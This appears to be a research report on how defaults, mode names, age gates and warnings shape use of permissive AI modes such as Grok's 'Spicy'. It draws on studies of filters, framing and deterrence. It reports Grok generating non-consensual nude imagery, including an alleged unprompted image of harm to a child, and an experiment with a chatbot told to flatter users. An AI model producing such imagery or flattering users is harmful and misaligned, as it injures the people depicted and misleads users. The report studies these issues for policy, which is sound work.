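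TalkTalk's rise from 20% to 36% is consistent with the tick itself having a modest effect. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group that opposes such filtering, suggests in *Ofcom report shows consumers don't want filters* that the extra 16 points were customers who "simply clicked continue". ISPreview points instead to the publicity around TalkTalk's filter. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

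Nor do they show how many people wanted a filter. The Open Rights Group complained that Ofcom had not separated households with children from the rest, and an adult living alone has little use for parental controls. In Ofcom (2014) research published that January, parents without controls mostly said that they trusted or supervised their children, but many admitted "not getting around" to considering them. An automatic filter changes the outcome for this last group without overriding a decision they had made.

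A peer told the House of Lords that 61% of Sky's existing customers were on its filter's age-13 setting, while 1% had chosen the stricter PG setting and 8% the looser 18 setting (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Debate*, 2016). Sky's default for new customers was the age-13 setting, loosening to 18 after 9pm. If existing customers were given the same default, most of those who kept the filter left it at the level Sky had chosen.

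About 30% of the customers Sky contacted ended up with no filtering, so the default did not stop people who wanted the filter off from turning it off. An AI company that leaves its permissive mode off by default should similarly expect many users to stay in the ordinary mode and those who want adult content to turn the permissive mode on. The broadband figures suggest that far more users might choose the permissive mode if the company instead asked everyone to choose at sign-up. The comparison is limited because a broadband filter covers a whole household and controls what people can view, while a permissive mode controls what one person can make. The broadband figures also do not measure harmful behaviour.

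### Teen accounts on Instagram

An even larger share of users keep Instagram's default settings for teenagers. In September 2024, its owner, Meta, began placing teenagers in "Teen Accounts", which are private by default and limit sensitive content and messages from strangers. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions.

The 97% figure reflects both the default settings and the rule that teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. Some of the 97% may therefore have wanted looser settings but been unable to change them. Users aged 16 and 17 can make the change themselves and would be a better test of the default alone, but the figure excludes them. It also excludes teenagers who avoided the restrictions by giving a false adult birth date and whom Meta did not identify as minors.

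### How Google turned its filters off by default

The default setting in the Gemini API, which developers use to build applications on Google's models, has become more permissive, for example. Google's documentation from the time of Gemini 1.5 listed four adjustable categories of harm, with "Block some" as the default threshold. The current thresholds are listed below, from strictest to loosest.

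| Threshold | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Block most | Content with a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | Medium or high probability |
| Block few | High probability only |
| Block none | Nothing, but the developer still receives safety ratings |
| Off | Nothing, and the developer receives no ratings |

Google stopped applying the filters by default to some models before Gemini 2.5, the first model for which the current documentation gives "Off" as the default. On 24 September 2024, it released updated versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash. *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced that the filters would not apply to these models by default, so that developers could "determine the configuration best suited for their use case". Simon Willison, a software developer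 who writes about AI, called this "a welcome change".

The documentation was confusing for some time afterwards. A later version of Google's guide listed the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for all others, but another paragraph still described medium-and-above blocking as the general default. *Safety and content filters*, Google's guide for cloud customers, now lists "Off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, yet one of its code examples still labels "medium and above" as the default. A developer who relied on the outdated passages could wrongly believe that filters were running.

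Google turned its filters off by default but barely changed its advice to developers. When "Block some" was the default, Google called it a baseline designed for most uses and told developers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently required it. A developer who treats the default as a recommendation would have kept the filters on before the change and would leave them off now.

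A developer who changes a setting may still leave most of the filters off. The current guide's sample code sets only the hate speech filter, at its strictest threshold. The other categories stay at the default, so an application built on that sample would filter hate speech but not sexual or dangerous content. Google has also added a category for election-related content, which it now supports only in some models and regions, and the current guide includes one for attempts to bypass the filters.

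The thresholds are part of the finished application's code, so one developer's decision, or failure to make one, can determine the filtering for everyone who uses the application. Similarly, when X offered Grok's image editing to all its users, they did not have to choose a permissive mode first.

According to Google, the protections that developers cannot turn off also cover personal data, such as financial account numbers and national identity numbers. The guides do not list sexual images of adults made without consent among these fixed protections. When the adjustable filters are off, the main safeguards against such images may be the model's own refusals and any checks the developer adds. Google's rules on prohibited uses still apply, but they do not technically prevent an application from generating the images.

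The new default probably matters little to developers who set out to build a harmful application, since the earlier guide already offered "Block none". It is more likely to affect developers who never thought about the filters. The resulting harm depends on how often the model itself refuses. In Hu and colleagues' test of OpenAI's models, the models' training prevented most of the harm even without filters.

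Google's announcement included no figures on misuse before or after the change. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because the models changed on the same day as the default. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick wrote that the new versions refused less often and gave more helpful responses across many topics, so a rise in harmful outputs could have come from the models, the missing filters or both. A fairer test would be to run the same model on the same requests with the filters at "Block some" and at "Off". Google could also use its records to compare applications that kept "Block some" by choice with those that inherited "Off", though careful developers might attract different users.

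The current default, "Off", makes it harder for developers to notice a rise in the share of sexual or dangerous content. They receive no ratings, so they would need their own monitoring, whereas "Block none" still gives them a rating for each reply, which they could use to spot the rise.

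## What the name of a mode tells users

A mode's name can affect only the people who see it, unlike a default, which mostly affects people who never open the settings. Two companies could offer the same software, one as "Spicy" and the other as "adult mode". If their users then asked for different things, the names would have influenced their requests or attracted different kinds of people.

### Four ways a label could work

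A label may give users information about what the system will do. Someone who reads "uncensored" may expect help with anything and try a request that would have seemed pointless with an ordinary chatbot. If labels work only in this way, each one should increase only the kinds of request it describes. The effect should also fade as users learn from refusals what the system allows.

Users may also infer from a mode's name what other people do there and consider normal. "Spicy" makes sexualised pictures sound like harmless fun. Any effect on perceived norms should be larger on a social network, where users see each other's pictures, than in a private chat. It should shrink if users learn what others actually ask for.

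People can be drawn to something because it is restricted, so a label that marks a mode as off limits to some people could attract curious users. That would raise the share of users in the permissive mode but would not necessarily change what they ask for.

A mode's name may also make users feel less responsible for what they generate and see the company as more responsible, because a company that puts a named option in its menu appears to approve of what the option produces. This effect should be strongest for requests that users have doubts about, such as a sexualised picture of a colleague, and much weaker for erotica about invented adults, which users have no need to justify.

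The table applies these four ideas to five labels. The entries are predictions, not findings.

| Label | Information | Norms | Attraction | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adult mode" | More sexual requests, but no more about weapons or hacking | Little change, since "adult" also suggests maturity | Strong for minors, weak for adults | May stay with users, whom the name addresses as adults |
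| "Spicy" | More sexual requests, with no clear limit | More sexualised pictures made as jokes | Moderate | Shifts to the company, especially if a preset adds instructions |
| "Unhinged" | Few new topics, since the word describes a manner | More insults and provocation | Moderate | Shifts to the chatbot's character |
| "Uncensored" | More requests of every kind, including dangerous ones | More requests that other products refuse | Strong for people who dislike restrictions | Unclear, since the company seems to leave the judgement to users |
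| "Off" | Depends on whether the reader knows which filter is off | Little or none | Little or none | Stays with a developer who selects it, but may shift to the company if it is the default |

Suppose a company renamed its "Spicy" mode "adult mode", and requests for erotica stayed the same while requests to undress real people fell. The information in the name could not easily explain this, because both names suggest sexual content, but a change in norms or in how responsible users felt could. If instead fewer people turned the mode on, and those who did made the same requests as before, it would be more likely that the new name simply attracted fewer people.

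None of these effects changes the compliance rate, so even a label that attracts many more misuse requests adds little harm if the system refuses nearly all of them.

### Driver-assistance names and private browsing

The clearest evidence that a product's name changes what people think it allows comes from cars. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked what was safe to do while a driver-assistance system was running. Each driver answered for two of five names, picked at random: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. All five systems steer and control speed but need an attentive driver. Interviewers did not mention the brands or describe the systems.

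The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, reported how drivers interpreted the names of automated driving systems in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Of the drivers asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. They were also more likely to think it safe to read a book, text or look at the scenery. Six percent thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

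Because the names each driver heard were chosen at random, the differences must come from the names, though not necessarily from the words alone. Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may have influenced their answers. The same would apply to a survey about "Spicy" today, after the publicity about Grok.

The drivers' beliefs also did not match how the systems worked. Of the five systems, only Super Cruise did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet at most a third of respondents thought hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise. The share was much higher for Autopilot, even though its manual called its steering a "hands-on feature".

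The survey measured opinions, not driving. IIHS describes fatal crashes in which Autopilot was engaged and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but these crashes can't show that the name caused anyone to let go. The nap figures also suggest that a name's influence is limited, since even the most misleading one led very few people to think something plainly dangerous was safe.

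Private browsing is closer to a permissive mode because people switch it on for particular tasks, often to hide visits to adult websites from other people who use the same device. The mode deletes the browser's own record of a session but does not stop websites, employers or internet providers from recording what the user does.

Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, asked 460 people in the United States to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each participant read one of 13 explanations of its private mode. Twelve came from real browsers, and the researchers wrote a deliberately vague thirteenth. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations.

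Many participants overestimated the protection. More than half (56.3%) thought Google would not save their searches even if they were logged in to a Google account, 37.0% thought an employer could not track them on its own network, and 27.1% expected better protection against viruses. On the 14 questions whose answers did not depend on the browser or the situation, people who had read the vague explanation averaged 10.4 correct answers. Only those who had read the old or new explanation from Chrome's desktop version scored significantly higher, averaging 11.3 and 11.1 respectively. Both explanations listed things the mode does not do, such as hiding activity from an employer.

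Wu and colleagues partly blame the name. One participant reasoned that collecting a user's IP address "would defeat the purpose of privacy", and another said that private mode "sounds" more secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that browser makers consider renaming the mode. But their experiment compared explanations of the mode and introduced it to every participant as "private browsing mode", so it could not measure the effect of a different name.

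A few words in an explanation can mislead users. Firefox's mobile version advertised "tracking protection" without explaining that this meant protection against advertising trackers. Among people who read that text, 37.1% thought their internet provider could not track them, compared with 5.9% of those who read Firefox's longer desktop text. A company that calls a mode "uncensored" and adds one vague line about safety could similarly confuse users about what it forbids.

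Some people also said they used private mode for riskier browsing. One turned it on for protection before visiting "a site that may be questionable". This fits the idea that people act on what they think a mode does, though this person may have visited such sites without it.

Users who expect too much of a permissive mode should discover their mistake sooner than users of private browsing, because the mode refuses their request within seconds. One participant in the browser study had tested whether Google remembered her private searches. When Google did not suggest an earlier search to her again, she wrongly concluded that it had kept no record. Users of a permissive mode will find a mistake harder to notice when the mode's filter fails. If it produces a fake nude of a real person, the user may conclude that the company allows such pictures.

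### What game names suggest about other people

Psychologists and economists have studied norms by changing only the name of a game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate. Each earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had 48 male American college students play seven rounds of the same game, called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reports that cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game. The students' reputations for cooperating, as judged beforehand by their peers, did not predict who cooperated.

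The researchers found a similar effect among 40 Israeli pilot trainees. The trainees expected more cooperation from each other when the game had the communal name, but their flight instructors, who only made predictions, did not expect the name to matter. A company's staff may likewise misjudge how a mode's name will affect its users.

A name could have this effect by making players care more about each other or by changing what they expect the other player to do. Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and Munkhammar (2012) tried to separate these explanations in *Social Framing Effects*. In their first experiment, 448 students in Stockholm played a single round. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 Swedish kronor (about $7), and if neither did, each earned 20. If only one cooperated, that player earned 5 and the other earned 80. The instructions called the game either the "Stock Market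 Game" or the "Community Game" and were otherwise identical.

26.4% of players cooperated under the stock market name, and 44.9% did under the community name. For some players, a computer made the partner's choice, cooperating as often as real players had under the same name. The partner still received the money but knew nothing about the game. The difference between the names then almost disappeared, with 26.8% cooperating under the stock market name and 28.7% under the community name.

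The test in which a computer made the partner's choice doesn't settle why the community name affected players. If the name had simply made people more generous, they should still have been more generous to this partner. But a name that made them expect more cooperation should have affected them here too, because they knew that the computer copied real people's behaviour. Mollerstrom and the other researchers suggest that players want to reward a partner who chooses to cooperate, not one whose choice a computer has made.

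They therefore ran two further experiments. In one, 137 students played against a passive partner who did learn the game's name and the student's choice. The name again made no significant difference, so a wish to look generous probably did not explain the first result. In the other, with 272 students, the second player could respond to the first player's move instead of having to guess it. The name could therefore affect the response only by changing how much the second player valued cooperation, and it had no significant effect.

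This supports the view that names change people's beliefs about others but not their preferences. The support is weaker than it looks because the last two experiments used only students from the Stockholm School of Economics. In the first experiment, cooperation at that school was 20.7% under one name and 34.6% under the other, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also did not compare simultaneous and sequential moves within a single experiment.

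Other studies also suggest that labels work by changing what players expect of each other, but they disagree about the direction of the effect. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that people contributed more to a common fund when the game was called the Wall Street game. This reversed effect also disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' expectations of each other. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) used a game in which one person alone decides how to divide money, so beliefs about the other person's choice matter little. Labels did not change how people behaved in that game.

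The basic effect is also less reliable than the two best-known studies suggest. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* lists 11 comparisons and marks only those two as clearly significant. In three of the others, people cooperated slightly or somewhat less under a community name. None of the comparisons with a neutral name found a significant difference. In the paper's own experiment, with 188 people, contributions were higher under "Community" than under "Wall Street" over ten rounds, but not in a one-round game. Sensitivity to names may also vary between groups. *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) found that women responded strongly to the name of a prisoner's dilemma and men did not.

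The game studies give the most reason to expect a permissive mode's name to affect users when other people are involved. Someone who posts pictures to a public feed has reason to think about how others will react, and the name "Spicy" may lead them to expect amusement. Someone who generates images alone has nobody to coordinate with, and the experiments give little reason to expect the name to change what they want.

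### Whether restrictive labels attract people

The psychologist Bushman has tested two theories that make opposite predictions about warning labels. In what Bushman calls the "forbidden fruit" theory, people want something more because an authority has restricted it, while in the "tainted fruit" theory they want it less because they learn from the label that it is harmful.

In 1996, Bushman and Stack warned that labels on violent television programmes could attract viewers they were meant to put off. A later meta-analysis by Bushman and Cantor, covering different media, found that ratings and descriptions signalling mature content had a small effect, attracting boys and young men aged 11 to 22.

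Nije Bijvank and colleagues showed 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of invented video games with different labels, according to HealthDay. Participants of all ages were keener to play games with restrictive age ratings. They also preferred games labelled as violent, and this preference was especially strong among boys.

In a Reuters report carried by Fox News, Elly Konijn, one of the researchers, says that a more restrictive age label made a game more attractive. This was true even for children of seven and eight. The violence labels more strongly attracted young people who tend to do the opposite of what they are told, a trait psychologists call reactance.

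The children rated how much they wanted made-up games. They did not have to buy one, get past a parent or play it for an hour, so their answers may overstate what they would do. The result is still a reason for concern about the label "adult mode", because it works like an age rating and may be most tempting to the teenagers it is supposed to exclude.

The theory is less useful for explaining how adults respond, because the label "adult mode" doesn't restrict them. "Uncensored" means that a restriction has been removed, so it isn't a warning either. It might still appeal to people high in reactance by reminding them of what other products forbid, but the studies of television and games did not test such a label. They also measured interest in watching or playing something, so they cannot show whether labelling something as forbidden makes people more willing to harm someone.

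### Experiments with labels on chatbots

No published study appears to have varied only the name of a permissive mode. The closest AI experiments changed what people read about an ordinary chatbot.

For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) recruited 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support. According to Scientific American, one group read beforehand that the AI had no motives and merely completed text, another that its makers had trained it to have empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. About half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

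The positive description was the most persuasive. Of the people who read it, 88% saw the chatbot as empathetic, while 79% of the neutral group saw it as neutral and only 44% of the negative group believed it was manipulative, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*. Those who read the positive description also rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly.

People who thought the AI cared about them also wrote in a more positive tone, the chatbot replied more positively, and the difference grew as they talked. If this also happens in permissive modes, a name like "unhinged" could lead users to open with something provocative and get a more provocative reply, even if the mode used the ordinary system prompt.

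However, that comparison of tone grouped people by what they believed about the chatbot, not by the description they had read. The difference could therefore be a selection effect, since people who were already cheerful may have been more likely both to see the chatbot as caring and to write warmly to it. The priming statements were also much more explicit than a one-word name, and a warmer or colder tone is very different from a misuse request.

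*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent, preregistered experiment on whether labels could weaken a chatbot's influence. The analysis covered 2,610 of the 2,800 people recruited. Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that such flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict.

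Each person sent eight messages, with one of four banners above the chat.

| Condition | What the banner told people |
|---|---|
| No label | Nothing |
| Basic | The chatbot is AI, not human |
| Flattery warning | It is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong |
| Flattery and harm warning | The same, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being |

The basic label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). The warnings did not change how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared for them.

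The warnings also did not significantly change what participants concluded about the conflict. Those who saw a warning were about as sure they had been in the right as those who saw no label, and about as willing to apologise or put things right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery may influence them by making them feel understood.

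This doesn't quite prove that the warnings were useless. The researchers had chosen 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the data are compatible with the flattery warning reducing people's belief that they were in the right by up to 0.19 and the longer warning reducing it by up to 0.20. The evidence against a useful effect of the longer warning on willingness to repair the conflict is stronger, because the interval for that effect stops at 0.09.

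Many studies of names measure only opinions. Teoh asked drivers what they thought was safe, and Nije Bijvank asked participants what they would like to play. Ibrahim and colleagues measured both opinions of the system and conclusions about a real situation, and only the opinions clearly changed. If a company renamed "Spicy", a survey might show that users thought the mode was stricter even though their requests had not changed.

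The result also bears indirectly on responsibility. The chatbot told users that they had done nothing wrong, and a warning that its approval might be worthless did not reliably make them doubt themselves. If a permissive label reassures users in a similar way, a small-print warning beside it may not undo the effect. But the chatbot gave its approval in a conversation about the user's own behaviour, and it is unknown whether a name in a menu reassures users similarly. The experiment also did not measure whom users would hold responsible.

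### Whether Grok users took "uncensored" as a promise

Complaints show what some paying users expected from a permissive product. For *I Want Everything Completely Uncensored*, Novak (2026) used a freedom of information request to obtain complaints about Grok from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection. The FTC had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153. Many were about cancelling a subscription or limits on use, and the phrase "bait and switch" came up often.

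The complaint behind the article's title came from a user in Texas in April 2026, who had trouble making "100% explicit and 100% uncensored" deepfakes. The user wanted "everything completely uncensored" but quoted no advertisement or label in which xAI had promised it. The user also said they did not want to abuse anything, so they apparently did not regard explicit deepfakes as abuse in themselves. They did not say in the complaint whom the deepfakes would depict or whether that person had agreed.

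Other users relied on what Grok had done before. A subscriber in Minnesota complained in May 2026 that Grok had begun to block nearly every video request. The user retried the pictures and prompts from earlier videos that had worked, and Grok blocked all of them. The user said this felt like "a bait and switch". A user in New Jersey, who had written fiction with Grok since December, objected that it now refused scenes about kidnapping and lectured the writer on morality.

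For these two users, the product's past behaviour seems to have mattered more than any label in its menu. This fits the idea that people learn what a mode allows by trying it. A company that tightens a permissive mode may therefore face complaints that it broke a promise, even if it never called the mode "uncensored".

Users can treat a product description as binding, though. A complaint from South Carolina accused xAI of false advertising because Grok allegedly ignored the custom instructions that xAI invited users to enter in its settings. The complaint concerned a personalisation feature, not a permissive mode, but a user who takes that setting literally might well take "uncensored" literally too.

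According to Novak, at least one user complained of the opposite problem, alleging that Grok had produced disturbing images without a prompt, including images of a child being harmed and of the user "with no clothes on".

Novak could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details. People who write to a regulator are also unlikely to be typical users, and someone whose misuse request succeeded has no reason to complain.

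## Age checks, payments and warnings before entry

Age checks, payments and warnings affect people who have already found a permissive mode and want to use it. They can keep children away from adult material or give someone time to drop a bad idea. They can also make users identifiable, which helps the police trace a person who makes a fake nude and may deter people from making one. Sometimes they only record the user's consent, which mainly helps the company, because it can later show that the user claimed to be an adult or accepted the rules.

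A gate that works against one kind of misuse may do nothing about another. A strict age check could stop a 15-year-old from making a fake nude of a classmate, but it would not stop a 40-year-old from making one of a colleague.

### What each gate could prevent

A self-declared age check asks users to enter a birth date or click a button. Lying takes no effort, so the check keeps out only those children who are unwilling to lie, and it doesn't identify users. It could reduce accidental access by children, but it has no obvious effect on misuse by adults.

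Document and face checks are harder to pass. Users photograph an identity document, or software estimates their age from a picture of their face. OpenAI also predicts users' ages from how they use their accounts, sometimes incorrectly. Document and face checks could reduce misuse by minors, and might also deter adults who fear that the company can connect their requests to their names. But a check that protects privacy by telling the company only that the user is over 18 lacks that deterrent.

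Strict checks also turn away adults who have no harmful intent. Fewer than 20% of visitors to adult sites are willing to complete a check by credit card, face scan or mobile ID, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Appendix*. The coalition, the adult industry's trade group, has an interest in making checks look burdensome. If the figure is roughly right, a strict check could drive away most of a permissive mode's users while barely affecting misuse, because most of those who leave probably wanted legal material.

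Requiring payment excludes people who have no card or don't care enough to pay, so it could reduce impulsive misuse and misuse from throwaway accounts. It also leaves a billing record, but that deters only people who think they are doing something wrong. The Texas user who complained to the FTC about being unable to make explicit deepfakes, for example, apparently saw no reason to hide from the authorities. Charging for a permissive mode also gives a company a financial reason not to turn away its keenest users.

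Warning messages can make people pause, tell them that something is illegal, or suggest that someone is watching, but they don't block anyone from entering. They are most likely to affect people who are curious or unsure of the law.

### Grok's age prompt

Poor design can weaken an age check. In August 2025, ten days after Grok Imagine launched, a coalition of consumer, privacy and child-safety groups asked US attorneys general and the FTC to investigate it. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), describes an age prompt that made it easier to claim to be an adult than to admit to being a child.

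According to the coalition, people who chose "Spicy" on a phone saw a pop-up asking for their year of birth, with 2000 already selected. Anyone who accepted that year counted as 24 or 25. The web version had two buttons. The "I am 18 or over" button stood out in white text on a black background, while the one for people under 18 had no highlighting.

The preselected year is a default, so a child who taps straight through is recorded by xAI as an adult without having typed anything false. With an empty field, children could still lie, but they would have to enter a false year deliberately. The prompt therefore gave xAI a record that users had declared themselves adults, but did little to exclude children or make anyone pause.

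EPIC (2025), a privacy group that signed the letter, calls the pop-up the only barrier between minors and the mode, but also notes that the Spicy option appeared only when the NSFW setting was on. Payment was another barrier until 7 August, three days after launch, when xAI made the tool free for everyone, according to the coalition. X later limited Grok's image generation to paying users.

The coalition did not measure how many children got past the age check. Even a strict check would have done little about its main complaint, fake nudes of real people. Grok's restriction on uploaded photographs was more relevant to that problem. When the coalition tested the product on 11 August, Grok did not offer "Spicy" for these photographs, but it still made nude videos from pictures it had generated itself, which could resemble real people.

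### Warnings on a decoy pornography site

The strongest evidence on warnings comes from two randomised trials in Australia. Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law scholar at the University of Tasmania, and colleagues set up a functioning men's fitness website called GetFit and placed fake advertisements on it. Visitors did not know they were in a study.

The advertisement in the first trial offered "barely legal" pornography, which the researchers used as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material. People who clicked on it either went straight to the site's entrance page or first saw one of four full-screen warnings. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports that 27% of the 100 people who saw no warning turned back, compared with between 38% and 52% in the four warned groups, which had 65 to 99 people each.

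The two most effective messages concerned the law. One warned that the police may obtain IP addresses, which can identify an internet connection. The other said that viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest", according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of crime prevention programmes. The remaining two described harm to viewers or to the women shown. The groups were too small to rank the messages reliably, but the results suggest that fear of being caught works better than an appeal to conscience.

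The second trial is closer to non-consensual sexual imagery. Its advertisement promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator and said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a nine-second animation of a man who uploads a picture and is then arrested. The table gives the results for the 528 participants in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022). The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

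| Group | People | Reached the entrance page | Clicked "enter" | Share of whole group | Share of those who reached the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 | 60% | 64% |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 | 43% | 78% |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 | 94 | 38% | 80% |

Both warnings significantly reduced the share of people who tried to enter, and the difference between their effects could be due to chance. The text warning cut attempts by a little over a quarter.

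The last column shows how a gate can create a selection effect. People who clicked past a warning were more likely to enter than people who had never seen one, probably because the less committed had already left. A company that added a warning before its permissive mode and measured only misuse requests per user might wrongly conclude that the warning had increased misuse.

Some of the effect in these trials may come from the interruption rather than the message, because the unwarned groups saw no extra screen. People who clicked "enter" were shown a maintenance notice, so nobody uploaded a picture, and some participants may only have wanted the pornography. The researchers also could not see whether those who turned back went to another site.

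The warning in the second trial mentioned only images of people who look under 18. Prichard and colleagues expect a message about crimes against adults to work better against the abuse of adults' images, but they did not test one.

The timing of a warning also matters. The participants saw the warning just after they clicked on a particular offer. Someone who switches on a permissive mode may not have decided what to ask for, so a warning at that point can only be general. A closer equivalent in an AI product would be a message shown when a user uploads a photograph of a person and asks for a sexualised version.

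### The warning and chatbot on Pornhub

A much larger project, reThink, shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning deterred people who stopped searching. From February 2021, people in the UK who searched Pornhub for terms associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning that such material is illegal, with a link to a confidential support service. In March 2022, the project added a chatbot whose scripted replies directed people to the same service.

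The WIRED headline *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* goes further than the data support. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) counts about 4.4 million displays of the warning, not people who stopped searching. The number of people is unknown because most of the data cover sessions, meaning the history stored by one browser on one device, which can last for months. Someone who used a phone and a laptop would count at least twice.

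Almost 82% of the roughly 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one warning. Scanlan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people stopped searching. But there are no data from before the warning existed, so nobody knows how many people would have made only one such search anyway. The researchers acknowledge that some users may have concluded that Pornhub did not have the material and looked for it elsewhere.

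The evidence for the chatbot's own effect is somewhat better, because the project switched it off for four weeks in the summer of 2023. The table compares July 2023 with July 2021 and July 2022.

| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, chatbot off for most of the month | 0.088% |

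The pattern is what we would expect if the chatbot reduced searches. However, the months are a year apart, and the project had also changed the warning's wording twice in May and June 2023. The rate was well below its July 2021 level in July 2023 even without the chatbot, so something else had probably lowered it too.

Few people accepted the offer of help. About 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the support service's website and at least 68 calls or chats that staff could link to the project. Some callers only wanted staff to remove the warning from their screens.

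Determined users may ignore warnings. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with people arrested for such offences. Most did not remember seeing any online warning, and those who did had closed it and carried on. These interviews can't show how often warnings fail, because people stopped by a warning would be unlikely to be in the sample.

### Repeated warnings and chatbot users

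People who use a permissive mode every day would see its warning many times, and the warning may lose its effect. Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, tested repeated messages on Pigg Party, a Japanese chat service popular with teenagers. A model identified users at high risk of committing or suffering violations linked to sexual grooming, such as requests for sexual photographs. A randomly chosen half of the users could then receive a message that said their behaviour resembled that of people who had been involved in trouble and reminded them of the rules.

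Over the next two weeks, women who received the message committed about 22% fewer violations than women in the control group, and a smaller reduction lasted for 12 weeks. The effect on men was not statistically significant. Takano and colleagues note that sexual predators are more often men, so the message may have worked mainly on potential victims. A third message had no significant effect on either sex. Users may have got used to the messages, or those who received three may have been harder to influence from the start.

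Research on warnings inside AI chatbots has mostly been about risks to the users themselves. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues gave 45 frequent ChatGPT or Claude users a browser extension that sent each reply to another AI model for checking. The extension ran invisibly for a week, and for the next week it showed users its warnings, which were mostly about possible errors, overconfidence and similar faults.

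Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They questioned, checked or corrected the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that was not significant across participants. A few also found the tool reassuring, and one felt more comfortable trusting replies it had not flagged.

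The study did not test whether warnings reduce misuse requests. Someone who wants a fake nude has little reason to welcome a warning that protects somebody else, unlike the participants, whom the warnings protected from bad advice. The extension had warning categories for fraud and for evading restrictions, but participants rated only a handful of those warnings, mostly as unhelpful.

### Where visitors went after age-check laws

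Age-check laws for pornography sites provide the best evidence on whether age checks reduce demand or shift it to other sites. Since January 2023, 25 US states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub responded by blocking all visitors in most of these states, while two large competitors, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without checks.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 Americans from 2022 to 2024. They compared changes in states where Pornhub had closed with changes in states where it was still open. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites:

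- about 50 had always been on sites that ignored the law, and stayed there;
- about 30 continued on the restricted sites, apparently through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location;
- about 10 moved to sites that ignored the law;
- about 10 stopped.

The restrictions therefore reduced time spent on the sites that imposed them by only about a fifth. The researchers could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people in the affected states still spent on sites that should have been closed to them.

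Search data show the same movement. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) estimates that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large non-complying site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPN services by 23.6%. The 51% probably overstates the loss of visitors, because Google counts VPN users as being in another state or country.

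These figures mostly measure what happens when a site closes, because Pornhub did not offer an age check that visitors in most of these states could pass. They also cover only adults, whom the laws were not meant to exclude, and omit private browsing. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, but viewing fell more on computers in households with children than in households without them. Brown and colleagues conclude that the effect on minors remains unclear.

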